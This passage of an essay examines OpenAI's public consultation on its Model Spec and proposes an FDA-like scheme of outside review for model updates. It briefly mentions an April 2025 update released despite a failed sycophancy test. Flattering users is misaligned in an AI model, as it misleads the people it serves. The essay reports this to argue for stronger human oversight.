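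OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed edits to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent; the automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings, so OpenAI would have to rely more on automation if it consulted many more people.

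OpenAI's staff then classified each proposal as either a clarification or a change of principle. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It said it would be less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. It didn't ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that feedback of this kind helps "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a generous description, since participants could advise the company but couldn't block its decisions. Their rankings also informed a document rather than a decision about any particular update.

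There were good reasons for some of these limits. Participants judged each answer on its own, without having to weigh one principle against another, and couldn't be expected to consider risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political persuasion. They also had to read English, which excludes most of the world. Asking 1,000 people about every update would take far too long, and asking them only which version they liked would be another A/B test.

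Participants had one advantage over people who rate their own chats, because they had no stake in seeing a stranger's business plan praised.

Outside reviewers have no product to launch, and they could keep test questions secret from the developer. But they would need access to unreleased models, and reviewers whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to object. A government agency would be more independent of the company, but an official who can reject an update because of its political answers can also pressure a company to favor the party in power.

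The FDA's advance plans suggest a way to divide the work. The public could help choose which conflicts matter, such as the one between honesty and pleasing the user, before anyone knows which update will be affected. Outside reviewers could check the tests and the limits. On political questions, they could check only whether the developer had measured and disclosed a shift. Staff could then release any update that stayed within the limits, but would need outside approval for one that didn't. If OpenAI had had such a plan in April 2025, its staff could not have let good user ratings outweigh a failed test for sycophancy.
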